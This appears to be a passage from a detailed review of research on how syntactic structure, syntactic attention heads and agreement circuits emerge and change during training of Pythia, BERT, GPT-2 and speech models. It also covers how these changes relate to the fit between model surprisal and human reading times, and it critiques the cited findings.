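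High energy is ambiguous too. If half of the predictions would improve with a slightly higher value of a and half with a slightly lower one, the average gradient is zero, but the average squared gradient isn't. The loss is then sensitive to the feature but doesn't push it consistently in either direction. The gradients are also taken with respect to the hidden states, whereas training changes the weights. "Still being shaped by the loss" is therefore a reasonable but loose reading of high Concept Energy. Wang and colleagues warn against citing high Concept Energy as evidence that the model uses a concept.

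Wang and colleagues also argue that the loss concentrates on a concept before the concept becomes easy to read. The first clear energy peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. But the first peak is the definition most favourable to this claim. Using the highest point of the energy curve instead lowers the counts to 8 and 7, and using the step by which half of the total energy has accumulated lowers them to 4 in each model. Part of speech, the most reliable case, doesn't show the pattern in either model even when using the first peak. The finding that Concept Energy mostly stays positive after its peak is safer because it doesn't depend on how the peak is dated.

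The continuing sensitivity may help explain why this information lasts when the chunks in the chunk gate did not. Parts of speech and dependencies still seem somewhat useful for next-token prediction, whereas the summarisation loss apparently favoured a cut at every word. Capacity probably matters too. A hidden state of 1,024 numbers can gain new features without losing old ones, but a single gate value can't both mark chunks and cut at every word.

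### Speech models learn syntax last

Speech models, unlike text models, have to identify words in continuous sound. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch. The models learned by filling in masked stretches of audio, without transcripts. At checkpoints throughout training, the researchers measured nine kinds of structure, ranging from basic acoustics to speech sounds, syllables, words and dependency trees. They used Hewitt and Manning's structural probe for the trees.

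The baseline for these results was a model of the same design trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds. This is a better baseline than chance, because a general ability to process sound is enough for a probe to recover some linguistic labels. In a model of the Wav2Vec2 type, most linguistic measures rose above this baseline around step 10,000. Parts of speech did so around step 25,000 and dependency trees around step 50,000.

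The order was similar in the other Wav2Vec2 model and in the first generation of HuBERT, a second design. In the second generation of HuBERT, the levels developed more in parallel. Second-generation models predict labels derived from a middle layer of the first generation, which already contains some linguistic structure. The order of learning therefore depends partly on what the model has to predict.

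Syntax may come last because a model has to recognise words before it can relate them. But parts of speech and dependencies also require context beyond a single word, and the model may be slow to combine information over longer stretches. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest suppressing information about word forms during training to see whether syntax still develops.

They analysed checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 100,000, so a temporary loss of structure late in training would be easier to detect than in Wang and colleagues' study, which used only a few late Pythia checkpoints. Most scores reached a ceiling and stayed there. The layers where each kind of structure was strongest settled between steps 10,000 and 50,000 and then shifted little. When the researchers continued training three of the models to step 200,000, most scores barely changed, and only the dependency probe's score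 improved consistently.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues summarise each trajectory with a fitted S-shaped curve, which can't rise and then fall. If a model lost phrase structure late in training, the decline would therefore show up only in the individual scores, which they plot in full for one model.

### A late jump in the distance between sentences

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, report a much later change in Pythia-410M. They used another language model to generate pairs of sentences related by a grammatical transformation, such as "The scientist discovered the formula" and "The formula was discovered by the scientist". They averaged each sentence's last-layer hidden states over all tokens, then measured the straight-line distance between the averages for each pair.

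This distance grew throughout training and rose sharply around step 64,000, which they interpret as a probable phase transition in how the model represents structure. In the same model, Wang and colleagues' part-of-speech probes improved fastest just before step 500.

The late jump is weak evidence of new syntax. If training doubled every number in the hidden states, the distance would double too, even with no change in grammar. Dividing it by the typical distance between unrelated sentences would correct for this. The passive sentence also contains "was" and "by", so part of the distance reflects extra words. The same problem affects the paper's finding that the differences between paired sentences cluster by transformation. Passives could cluster together because they all add similar function words. A fairer comparison would include pairs that differ by similar words but not in structure.

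Chen and colleagues also observe that the distance rises along with accuracy on some reasoning benchmarks. Many quantities rise during training, so this correlation doesn't show that reasoning depends on the change.

### Phrases and clauses in finished models

More direct evidence about phrases comes from models that have finished training. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained probes to identify the phrases of the Penn Treebank from the activations of pretrained transformers. Linear probes could also recover complete phrase-structure trees. The probes still did well on sentences altered to be grammatical but implausible, so they weren't relying only on familiar combinations of words. However, this alteration preserves parts of speech, which account for a good deal of phrase structure on their own.

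*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* looks for structure that a dependency tree leaves out. It covers 13 base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and compares three types of question. The examples in the table all begin with "What did she":

| Type of embedded clause | Rest of the question |
|---|---|
| Bare | see him eat? |
| Infinitival | expect him to eat? |
| Finite | think he ate? |

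The researchers trained structural probes on ordinary dependency trees, then measured the distance between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb. By their analysis, these words are one link apart in all three sentences, so a probe that had learned only dependency distances should give the same result for each. Instead, the pair was closer together in the finite clause than in the bare one, and further apart in the infinitival clause. This held in most layers of all 13 models. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on distances averaging between 2 and 3.

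The word "to" comes between the subject and verb in the infinitival clause, which could explain the greater distance there. But "to" can't explain why the finite pair is closer than the bare pair, since the words are adjacent in both. The main verbs also differ, so the researchers compared two sentences with the same main verb, "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?". The infinitival pair was again further apart in every model.

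They then replaced the hidden state of a main verb such as "expect" with that of a verb such as "think", and vice versa, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, and measured the distances between words in the later layers. If the models track clause structure, a verb that takes a finite clause should bring the embedded subject and verb closer together and push "what" further from the subject. Both distances changed as predicted for both swaps in 8 of the 13 models, and for at least one swap in 11. Swapping verbs of the same type had no consistent effect. The main verb therefore influences how most of these models represent the clause that follows, but the experiment doesn't test whether their predictions depend on that representation.

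The researchers offer one possible explanation from phase theory, a branch of Chomsky's syntax in which sentences are built in stages, called phases, and each phase is partly closed to later operations once complete. Verb phrases and finite clauses both count as phases. On this account, the boundary of the embedded verb phrase pushes the subject and verb apart, while a shared finite clause pulls them together. But phase theory doesn't determine which effect should be larger, so it would be just as compatible with a finite pair that was further apart than the bare one. The observed signs are therefore weaker support for it than they first appear.

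The result for the subject and verb may also have a simpler explanation. Universal Dependencies generally treats "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which puts it two links from "eat", whereas "he" and "ate" are one link apart. A probe trained on such trees should place "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". The researchers checked that the distances were equal, but they used a parser that follows a somewhat different scheme and attaches "him" to "eat". But attachment wouldn't explain the results for "what" and the embedded subject. Under Universal Dependencies these words would be closer in the finite question, but the models placed them further apart. The study gives good evidence that models distinguish types of clause, but less secure evidence that dependency trees can't capture how they do it.

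### How much of the evidence concerns phrases

Many studies have examined finished models, but they don't show how well those models represent phrases in particular. Graichen and colleagues put constituency, the grouping of words into phrases, in the same category as dependency parsing, so their figure of 85% for successful probing studies can't be broken down to give a rate for phrases. The evidence is also narrow, since 69% of the articles they reviewed tested only English and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. BERT reads the whole sentence at once, so its representation of a word may include information unavailable to a model that reads from left to right. Most studies of internal mechanisms cover only trained models, and Graichen and colleagues call for more work on how syntactic knowledge emerges during training.

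Dependency results give some information about chunks, but an overall score doesn't show which links a probe gets right. A probe can label "the" as a determiner from the word alone, whereas recognising "fish" as the object of "ate" requires connecting two chunks. Separate scores for links within chunks and links between them would be more useful than one average.

Pythia processes text from left to right, which limits link probes just as it limits chunk probes. Four of the five links in the cat sentence run from a word to a head that the model hasn't processed yet. Scores for such links may therefore level off even if the model is still learning grammar.

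Of the concepts that Wang and colleagues tracked, depth is the closest to nested phrase structure, since deeply embedded words tend to be many links from the root. Their evidence is weakest for depth and strongest for part of speech, which is the furthest from phrases of their four syntactic concepts.

Comparing a chunk probe at the same 19 checkpoints with a baseline that uses only part-of-speech information would show more directly whether phrases stay readable. This would not take much compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that all their reported experiments, which covered twelve concepts in two models, took about 155 GPU hours.

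## Syntactic attention and the fit to human reading

Attention heads can link words much as a dependency tree does, and researchers can measure these links without training a probe. In "The cat ate deeply fried fish", for example, one of BERT's heads may direct most of the attention from "fish" to "ate". If it does this for objects in general, it has specialised in the relation between verbs and their objects. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call such specialisation syntactic attention structure. They found that it forms abruptly in BERT, just before the model improves at grammar. They also trained models with a loss that penalised or rewarded the structure, which is a more direct test than a probe of whether a model needs it.

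### Scoring attention against a dependency tree

Chen and colleagues call the word that another word depends on its parent, which avoids confusion with attention heads. If α(i, j) is the attention that word i gives to word j, a head's guess at the parent of i is the word j with the largest value of

max(α(i, j), α(j, i))

A strong attention link in either direction counts. For each type of dependency, such as subject or object, the researchers pick the attention head that predicts it most accurately. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent these heads predict correctly.

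Five words in the cat sentence have a parent, so UAS is 0.8 if the head for objects predicts "fried" instead of "ate" as the parent of "fish" and the other four predictions are right. Four of the five links join neighbouring words, so a head can get some of them right from position alone. UAS could also stay level even if the best head for a relation changes from one checkpoint to the next.

### Structure first, then grammar

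Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three random starting points to fill in missing words, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP rose abruptly later, as the loss continued to fall. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones. After the jump, UAS was less stable in some runs than in others, but they describe a plateau, not a collapse like that of the chunk gate.

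*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that, around the time a model began to generalise on a BLiMP test, a few attention heads changed how much attention they sent to the word that determines which form is grammatical, such as the subject of a verb. The heads differed from test to test, and in some layers this attention stayed level or fell.

A structure can appear before an ability without causing it. Chen and colleagues compared 25 trained BERTs that differed only in their random seeds, and found no correlation between UAS and either BLiMP accuracy or the loss. They report R² values of −317 and −2,821, which can't be squared correlations because they are negative, so it is hard to tell how weak the relationship was. All 25 runs had presumably acquired the structure, so we can't learn much from them about models without it.

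### Training with the structure suppressed

To find out what happens without the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L(words) + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

L(words) is the ordinary loss for filling in missing words. The sum runs over pairs of words that a parser has linked, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

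| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, BLiMP accuracy was seven points lower and neither jump was clearly visible. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong if taken literally, because an accuracy of 0.67 is well above chance and they acknowledge that the model eventually achieves some of the same abilities in other ways. Rewarding the structure left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse. Forming these links therefore seems to help BERT, but having more of them than it would form by itself does not.

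The penalty may also suppress more than syntax. Linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. This could explain some of the drop on BLiMP. Penalising attention between unlinked words that are equally close would show how much.

Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended. The loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower than in ordinary training, but the one-point gain on BLiMP wasn't significant. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest loss, and this choice may exaggerate the benefit. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

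Longer suppression could prevent the structure from ever forming properly. At around step 6,000, the penalised model's loss began to fall quickly as it learned another strategy, which apparently relies more on distant words. Models released from the penalty well after that point never showed the usual jump in UAS, and models released while learning this strategy ended up worst on every measure. A finished model can therefore lack a structure that would have been useful because it learned another solution first.

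### Whether the finished model still uses these heads

The suppression experiments concern what a model needs while it learns, but a fully trained model might have syntactic heads that it no longer relies on. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this in the small version of GPT-2, an older model that reads from left to right. Earlier work had identified four heads in it that link verbs to their subjects. When the model processed "is" in "The woman by the window is", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend only to "window". If the heads determine which noun the model treats as the subject, the model should then give "dusty" a higher probability than "amused" as the next word.

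Their measure of this preference is 1 when the model behaves as if "woman" were the only noun and 0 when it behaves as if "window" were. Redirecting the syntactic heads lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly favoured the true subject. They also redirected random sets of four other heads, which had the larger effect on this measure in 12% of resampled comparisons, too many to conclude that the syntactic heads are special. On a second measure, which covers the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had the larger effect in 3.5% of comparisons, which does suggest a special role for the syntactic heads. The experiment used only 48 sentences, all with the same construction.

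Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes, or the heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training when they mattered more. If the second is right, a high UAS late in training would overstate how much the model depends on the structure. They could not test this because GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints, but they suggest repeating the experiment on Pythia.

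Some evidence points the other way. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies several heads in Gemma 3 1B that help connect a word like "what" to the later place in the sentence where it belongs. Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 52.3% to 54.9%. Multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. These changes are small, and the model barely beats guessing on this test, so a comparison with random heads would be important here too.

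### Surprisal and reading times

Suppressing syntactic attention is also part of an argument about human reading. People tend to spend longer on words to which a language model assigns low probability, and therefore high surprisal. Early in training, a model's surprisal matches reading times increasingly well, but later the match usually gets worse, even though the model keeps improving at predicting text. This decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost some human-like structure.

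The usual measure of the match is psychometric predictive power, the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal to a regression that predicts reading times:

ΔLL = LL(baseline + surprisal) − LL(baseline)

The log-likelihood LL is the logarithm of the probability that a regression assigns to the observed reading times. The baseline regression in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) includes the length and frequency of the current word and of the few words before it.

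Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, measured ΔLL in eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In most of the models, ΔLL peaked after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Model size made no systematic difference at that point, but by the end of training, the fit worsened as model size increased. Their baseline left out word frequency, and they note that including it might move the peak.

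### Rare words that become too easy

Frequency may also explain the decline. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, divided the words in four reading datasets into five groups by frequency. All the Pythia models got better at predicting rare words as training went on, which improved the fit up to step 1,000. After that, the models, especially the large ones, predicted rare words better than human readers seem to, so the regressions underestimated how long people spend on those words.

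An invented example shows why the uneven improvement matters. Suppose three words take 220, 240 and 280 milliseconds to read and have surprisals of 2, 4 and 8 bits. The line 200 + 10 × surprisal fits them perfectly. If training halves all three surprisals, a line with twice the slope fits just as well. But if only the rarest word's surprisal falls, from 8 bits to 5, no straight line fits all three words. The best-fitting line underestimates the time for the rarest word by about 9 milliseconds and overestimates the time for the middle word by about 13.

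Oh and colleagues also limited how much preceding text the fully trained models could use. Surprisal on rare words rose most in the larger models, so part of their advantage in predicting those words came from text further back. These results could all occur without a model losing any grammar.

### Does the peak coincide with specialised heads?

Aoyama and Wilcox proposed that the decline begins when specialised attention heads form. They studied syntactic attention and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to B, which helps the model continue the repetition.

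The Pythia models all process about 2.1 million tokens per step, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the heads. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. In a two-layer model, UAS jumped between 16 and 64 million tokens. Across the GPT-2 and Pythia models, the fit peaked near when the specialised heads formed, even when that was long before two billion tokens. The two billion figure therefore seems to result from how Pythia was trained. The pattern held in three of the four collections of reading data. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking dataset with known errors, which Aoyama and Wilcox think may explain the different result.

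In Pythia, the timings match only roughly, since syntactic attention passed Aoyama and Wilcox's threshold at about 0.5 billion tokens, well before the peak in fit. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Pythia's induction heads were still almost absent at 1.07 billion tokens and fully formed at the next checkpoint it examined. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Because these changes happened in the same period, the timing is weak evidence for any single cause.

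Specialised heads also don't always last. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that the induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia fell from 0.93 to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens. Induction heads aren't syntactic, but this is a clear case of a structure forming abruptly and then weakening within one training run.

### Removing heads and preventing them

If specialised heads directly harm the fit to reading times, removing them should improve it. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off each head in turn and compared the change in ΔLL with how specialised the head was. In Pythia-70M after two billion tokens of training, removing the stronger induction heads improved the fit to reading times from one set of newspaper readers, with a correlation of 0.7. But more than half of the models and checkpoints they tested showed no significant relationship, and the direction of the relationship generally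 differed between GPT-2 and Pythia.

They also report that none of their 200 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But by the standard test, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads would easily remain significant after that correction, so their report is a doubtful reason to dismiss that correlation. The changes of direction are a better reason to doubt that particular heads cause the decline.

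Preventing the heads from forming had a clearer effect. Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models on ten billion tokens with a penalty like Chen and colleagues'. By the end of training, models with suppressed syntactic attention tended to fit reading times better than the ordinary model. On a set of stories that people read one word at a time, the fit kept improving under the stronger penalty, while the ordinary model's fit declined. Suppressing induction heads gave mixed results, and Aoyama and Wilcox again treat MECO as an exception.

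Under the weaker syntactic penalty, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. This resembles the rise and fall of the chunks, except that here the training loss was designed to remove the structure. BLiMP accuracy was lower the more strongly the penalty suppressed syntactic attention. The models with the least syntactic attention and the worst grammar therefore tended to match human readers best. If a worse fit were a sign of lost syntax, one would expect these models to match human readers worst.

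The suppressed models may fit human reading better simply because they are worse at predicting text. Comparing them with ordinary checkpoints that have the same loss would test this.

### Readers and short word sequences

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. Reading times may mostly reflect the statistics captured by bigram and trigram models, which predict each word from the one or two words before it, respectively. If so, a language model should fit reading times best early in training, when its predictions are closest to those statistics, and the fit should decline as the model learns to use more context.

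Michaelov and Levy compared surprisal with reading times for checkpoints from three model families. The more closely a checkpoint's surprisal matched that of bigrams or trigrams, the better it predicted how long people read. In Pythia, the match to bigrams and the match to the time readers first spent on a word correlated at 0.993 on one dataset and 0.967 on another. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise early and then fall will correlate strongly. But surprisal computed directly from word counts also predicted reading times better with one word of context than with two or more, which supports the explanation without relying on a neural network.

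This account also explains a result that Aoyama and Wilcox cite as support for their own. A GPT-2 model with no attention layers showed no decline in fit. They expected this because the model has no heads, but it also can predict each word only from the one before, so its predictions can't move beyond bigrams. Their one-layer model did show a decline. A single layer can't form induction heads, so the decline doesn't require them.

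The two accounts might make different predictions about the suppressed models. Suppression seemed to make BERT rely more on distant words. If it also made the GPT-2 models less like bigram models, but they still fitted human reading better, that would count against Michaelov and Levy's explanation.

### What a worse fit implies

ΔLL depends on a language model only through the probabilities it gives to words, so two models with identical probabilities have the same ΔLL even if only one has syntactic heads. A decline in ΔLL therefore proves that the model's probabilities have become less useful for predicting reading times, but not that the model has lost any syntactic structure. A model could also lose such structure without a decline if it found another way to produce the same probabilities.

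The decline also depends on which human measure researchers use. Michaelov and Levy point to recent work in which models trained on more data got worse at predicting reading times but better at predicting other measures of language processing.

Predictions that fit human reading may also persist in a model's earlier layers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) found that surprisal from the internal layers of large models often matched human data at least as well as surprisal from smaller models did. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that this analysis chose the best layer for each dataset and evaluated it on the same data, which favours the internal layers.

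Other studies suggest that different layers match different aspects of reading. In *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), hidden states from early layers predicted the time readers first spent on a word better than surprisal did, while surprisal better predicted total reading time. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes work in which shallow layers better matched ordinary reading and deeper layers better matched the difficulty of complicated sentences. These studies compare layers, not checkpoints, so they don't show a shift during training.

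Aoyama and Wilcox's curves cover only the first 10 billion of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. To find out whether syntactic attention itself persists, researchers would have to measure UAS late in training and redirect the attention heads at several checkpoints.

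## Circuits and features that change while behaviour stays the same

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked the circuit (the set of heads and neurons) that carries out subject–verb agreement. They intervened on these heads and neurons at each training checkpoint of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. All eleven models learned agreement within the first 2% of training and mostly kept it, but the circuit continued to change.

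### Measuring what one part contributes

"The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and its partner "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The agreement gap G is the model's average preference for the verb that fits the original sentence:

G = average of log(p("is") / p("are"))

G should be positive for the original sentence and negative for its partner. In the finished Pythia-1B, G averages +3.48 for the originals and −3.48 for their partners across 192 such pairs, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

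To measure how necessary a component is, Yao and colleagues replace its activations with their average over many sentences, which removes any information about whether the current subject is singular or plural. To measure how sufficient it is, they replace its activations with those it has for the partner sentence and leave the input unchanged.

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_partner)

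For one attention head in the finished model, averaging its activations lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so its necessity is 2.33/3.48, or 67%. Swapping its activations lowers the gap to −1.25, a change of 4.73. Changing the subject itself would lower the gap by 6.96, so the head's sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68%.

A component can be necessary without carrying grammatical number if the model needs it for every prediction. The swap guards against mistaking such a component for one that carries number. But a sufficient component may not be able to produce agreement by itself, because the rest of the network is still running during the swap.

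### An ability that mostly lasts

Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both sentences. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, so accuracy was below 2%. Median accuracy across the ten 410M runs was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. The median gap barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39.

In Pythia-1B, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, from 2 wrong pairs to 10 out of 192. The final model's mistakes come from sentences like "The key to the cabinets", where the noun nearer the verb differs in number from the subject. The model's average gap rose over the same period, from 3.21 to 3.48. So the behaviour didn't stay exactly the same, because the model became more confident on average but slightly easier to mislead.

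### One head takes over from two others

The table shows how much each of three attention heads in Pythia-1B contributed to agreement. Each score is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency, as a percentage. L15H7 means head 7 in layer 15. Numbering starts at 0, so layer 15 is the last layer.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
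| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

Two heads in the last layer carried almost all of the signal at first. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and it remained so until the end of training. Tracking only L15H7 would have shown its score rising to 51% and then falling to 4%. Phrase F1 in the chunk-gate network follows a similar curve, but in this model another head took over L15H7's function.

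L15H7 may be the kind of leftover head that Timkey and Linzen suspected in GPT-2. To confirm this, one would have to check that the head still attends to subjects at the end of training, when it hardly affects the verb.

Yao and colleagues report that none of their models had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. This may make the change look larger than it was, since the third head can contribute very little, as in Pythia-1B at step 2,000, where it scored 7.2%. The top head stayed the same in four of the ten 410M runs. In the other six, the new top head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

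### Fewer neurons at the subject

Each transformer layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and whose units are called neurons. Pythia-1B has about 131,000 neurons. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by how much each one supports the correct verb, estimated as its activation times the gradient of the gap. They then estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons are needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency.

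| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median of ten runs | 472.5 | 153.5 | 51 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Almost all of the shrinking happened in the first eighth of training. After step 18,000, the neuron counts had no general downward trend, and four of the ten smaller models needed more neurons at the end than at step 50,000.

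Two of these four, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes (sudden jumps in training loss) around steps 83,000 and 123,000, and their neuron counts rebounded at the same time as the spikes. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability at agreement and relearned it, but training ended before its circuit could shrink again. Seed 3 kept the ability throughout and had time to return to a fairly small circuit, but none of the 12 neurons in its circuit at step 50,000 were among the 30 in its final one.

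The neuron sets in seeds 2 and 9 grew late in training, although these runs weren't outliers of this kind, so loss spikes can't explain every increase. However, the neurons were stable in the eight runs other than seeds 3 and 4. When Yao and colleagues compared the sets at steps 50,000 and 143,000 in these runs, at most two neurons from the smaller set were missing from the larger one.

In Pythia-1B, too, most of the important neurons stayed the same while the leading head changed. Yao and colleagues measured each neuron's effect with and without its path through a given head blocked. The part of the effect that disappeared when the path was blocked must have travelled through that head. Early in training, most of the leading neurons' signal went through L15H7. Later their routes were mixed, and by the end most of these neurons were connected to L13H7.

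### The finished circuit in Pythia-1B

For the final checkpoint, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit partly by hand. It has ten neurons at the subject, the head L13H7, and eight neurons at the last token before the verb. The subject neurons are active for plural nouns and nearly silent for singular ones. L13H7 carries this signal to the last token, where three neurons favour the correct verb and five oppose it. Averaging out the five opposing neurons increased the gap by about 25%.

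The whole circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Including every neuron in the same layers and positions, roughly 6,000 times as many, would raise these figures only to 83% and 88%. L13H7, the head from the worked example, reaches 67% and 68% by itself, so the circuit's neurons add only 11 and 15 points. This is partly because the subject neurons act through the head, whose score already includes much of their effect.

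The circuit also works on sentences it wasn't built from. Its sufficiency is 89% for "The guard that liked the doctor", 80% for "The guard that the doctor liked" and 82% for natural sentences from Wikipedia. It falls to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", so the neurons at the last token may be specialised for verbs that directly follow a noun.

The circuit doesn't explain how the model recognises the subject, the part of agreement closest to phrase structure. The ten subject neurons respond to plural nouns in general, so they would presumably respond to "cabinets" as well as "keys". The attention of L13H7 seems to single out the subject. When Yao and colleagues swapped only what the head takes from one token, swapping at the subject had more than twenty times the effect of swapping at the nearer noun. The head must use some cue to tell the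 nouns apart, which could be the phrase "the key to the cabinet" or something simpler, such as which noun came first. The sentence with "that the doctor liked" doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because its subject is also the first noun.

The evidence also covers only one grammatical phenomenon in English. The final circuit depended on several judgement calls, and Yao and colleagues don't claim it is complete or as small as possible. They don't explain why circuits shrink and change heads, though they suggest the early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

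### A stable algorithm with changing parts

The steps that heads carry out might stay the same even if the heads change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They also found heads that gained and lost functions while the models' performance held up. They tested whether the algorithm stayed the same on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

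In the circuit for this task, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others pass on this information, and "name-mover" heads use it to attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Copy-suppression heads also make the repeated name less likely.

In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Performance remained stable because other heads took over its role. In another task, completing a range of years, the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence lost this function late in training, just as a different head gained it.

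To test the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that performed each role at a given checkpoint. They then disrupted those heads and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting every component that could feed the same step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. These shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

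This is good evidence that one head can replace another of the same kind. However, the test starts from the algorithm found at the end of training and begins only once all the types of head are present, so it would miss a different, earlier algorithm. With a share of 50%, other mechanisms may also contribute, and those might change.

Whether an algorithm is stable also depends on how coarsely one describes it. Any circuit for agreement has to register the subject's number, carry it to the verb and choose a form. At that level of description, the algorithm in Pythia-1B could hardly have changed, although the set of heads and neurons that carried it out changed a great deal.

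For the agreement task, Tigges and colleagues measured performance and how much the circuits overlapped and varied in size, but they did not test whether the algorithm remained stable. Only the smallest model, Pythia-70M, showed a marked decline in performance late in training.

### Circuits for who did what

*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) applies a similar method to semantic roles, which describe how the participants in an event relate to it. The model should continue "The courier delivered the package to the" with a goal such as "office", but if "to the" becomes "with the", it should continue with an instrument such as "truck". The model has to relate words from different phrases to predict these roles, although the roles aren't phrases themselves.

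At each checkpoint, Aljaafari and colleagues defined the circuit as the 200 connections with the largest estimated effects. In Pythia-1B, the size of these circuits changed smoothly. Their faithfulness, the share of the model's accuracy that remains when only the circuit is active, was much less stable. For beneficiaries, faithfulness rose sharply at step 50,000, then dropped and partly recovered. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that a model can have a well-formed circuit that it temporarily doesn't use.

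The results from early in training are doubtful. Aljaafari and colleagues report that the instrument circuit becomes indispensable at step 32. But Wang and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's predictions were still approaching plain token frequencies at that point, so a working circuit for instruments is implausible. Calculating faithfulness involves dividing by the difference between the full model's accuracy and a baseline, which is probably close to zero so early in training. Yao and colleagues left out their earliest checkpoints because similar ratios were unstable.

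Aljaafari and colleagues also say that circuits take shape before they become indispensable, but their dates don't support this well. For the three roles with dates for both, the circuit became indispensable at or before the checkpoint where it stabilised.

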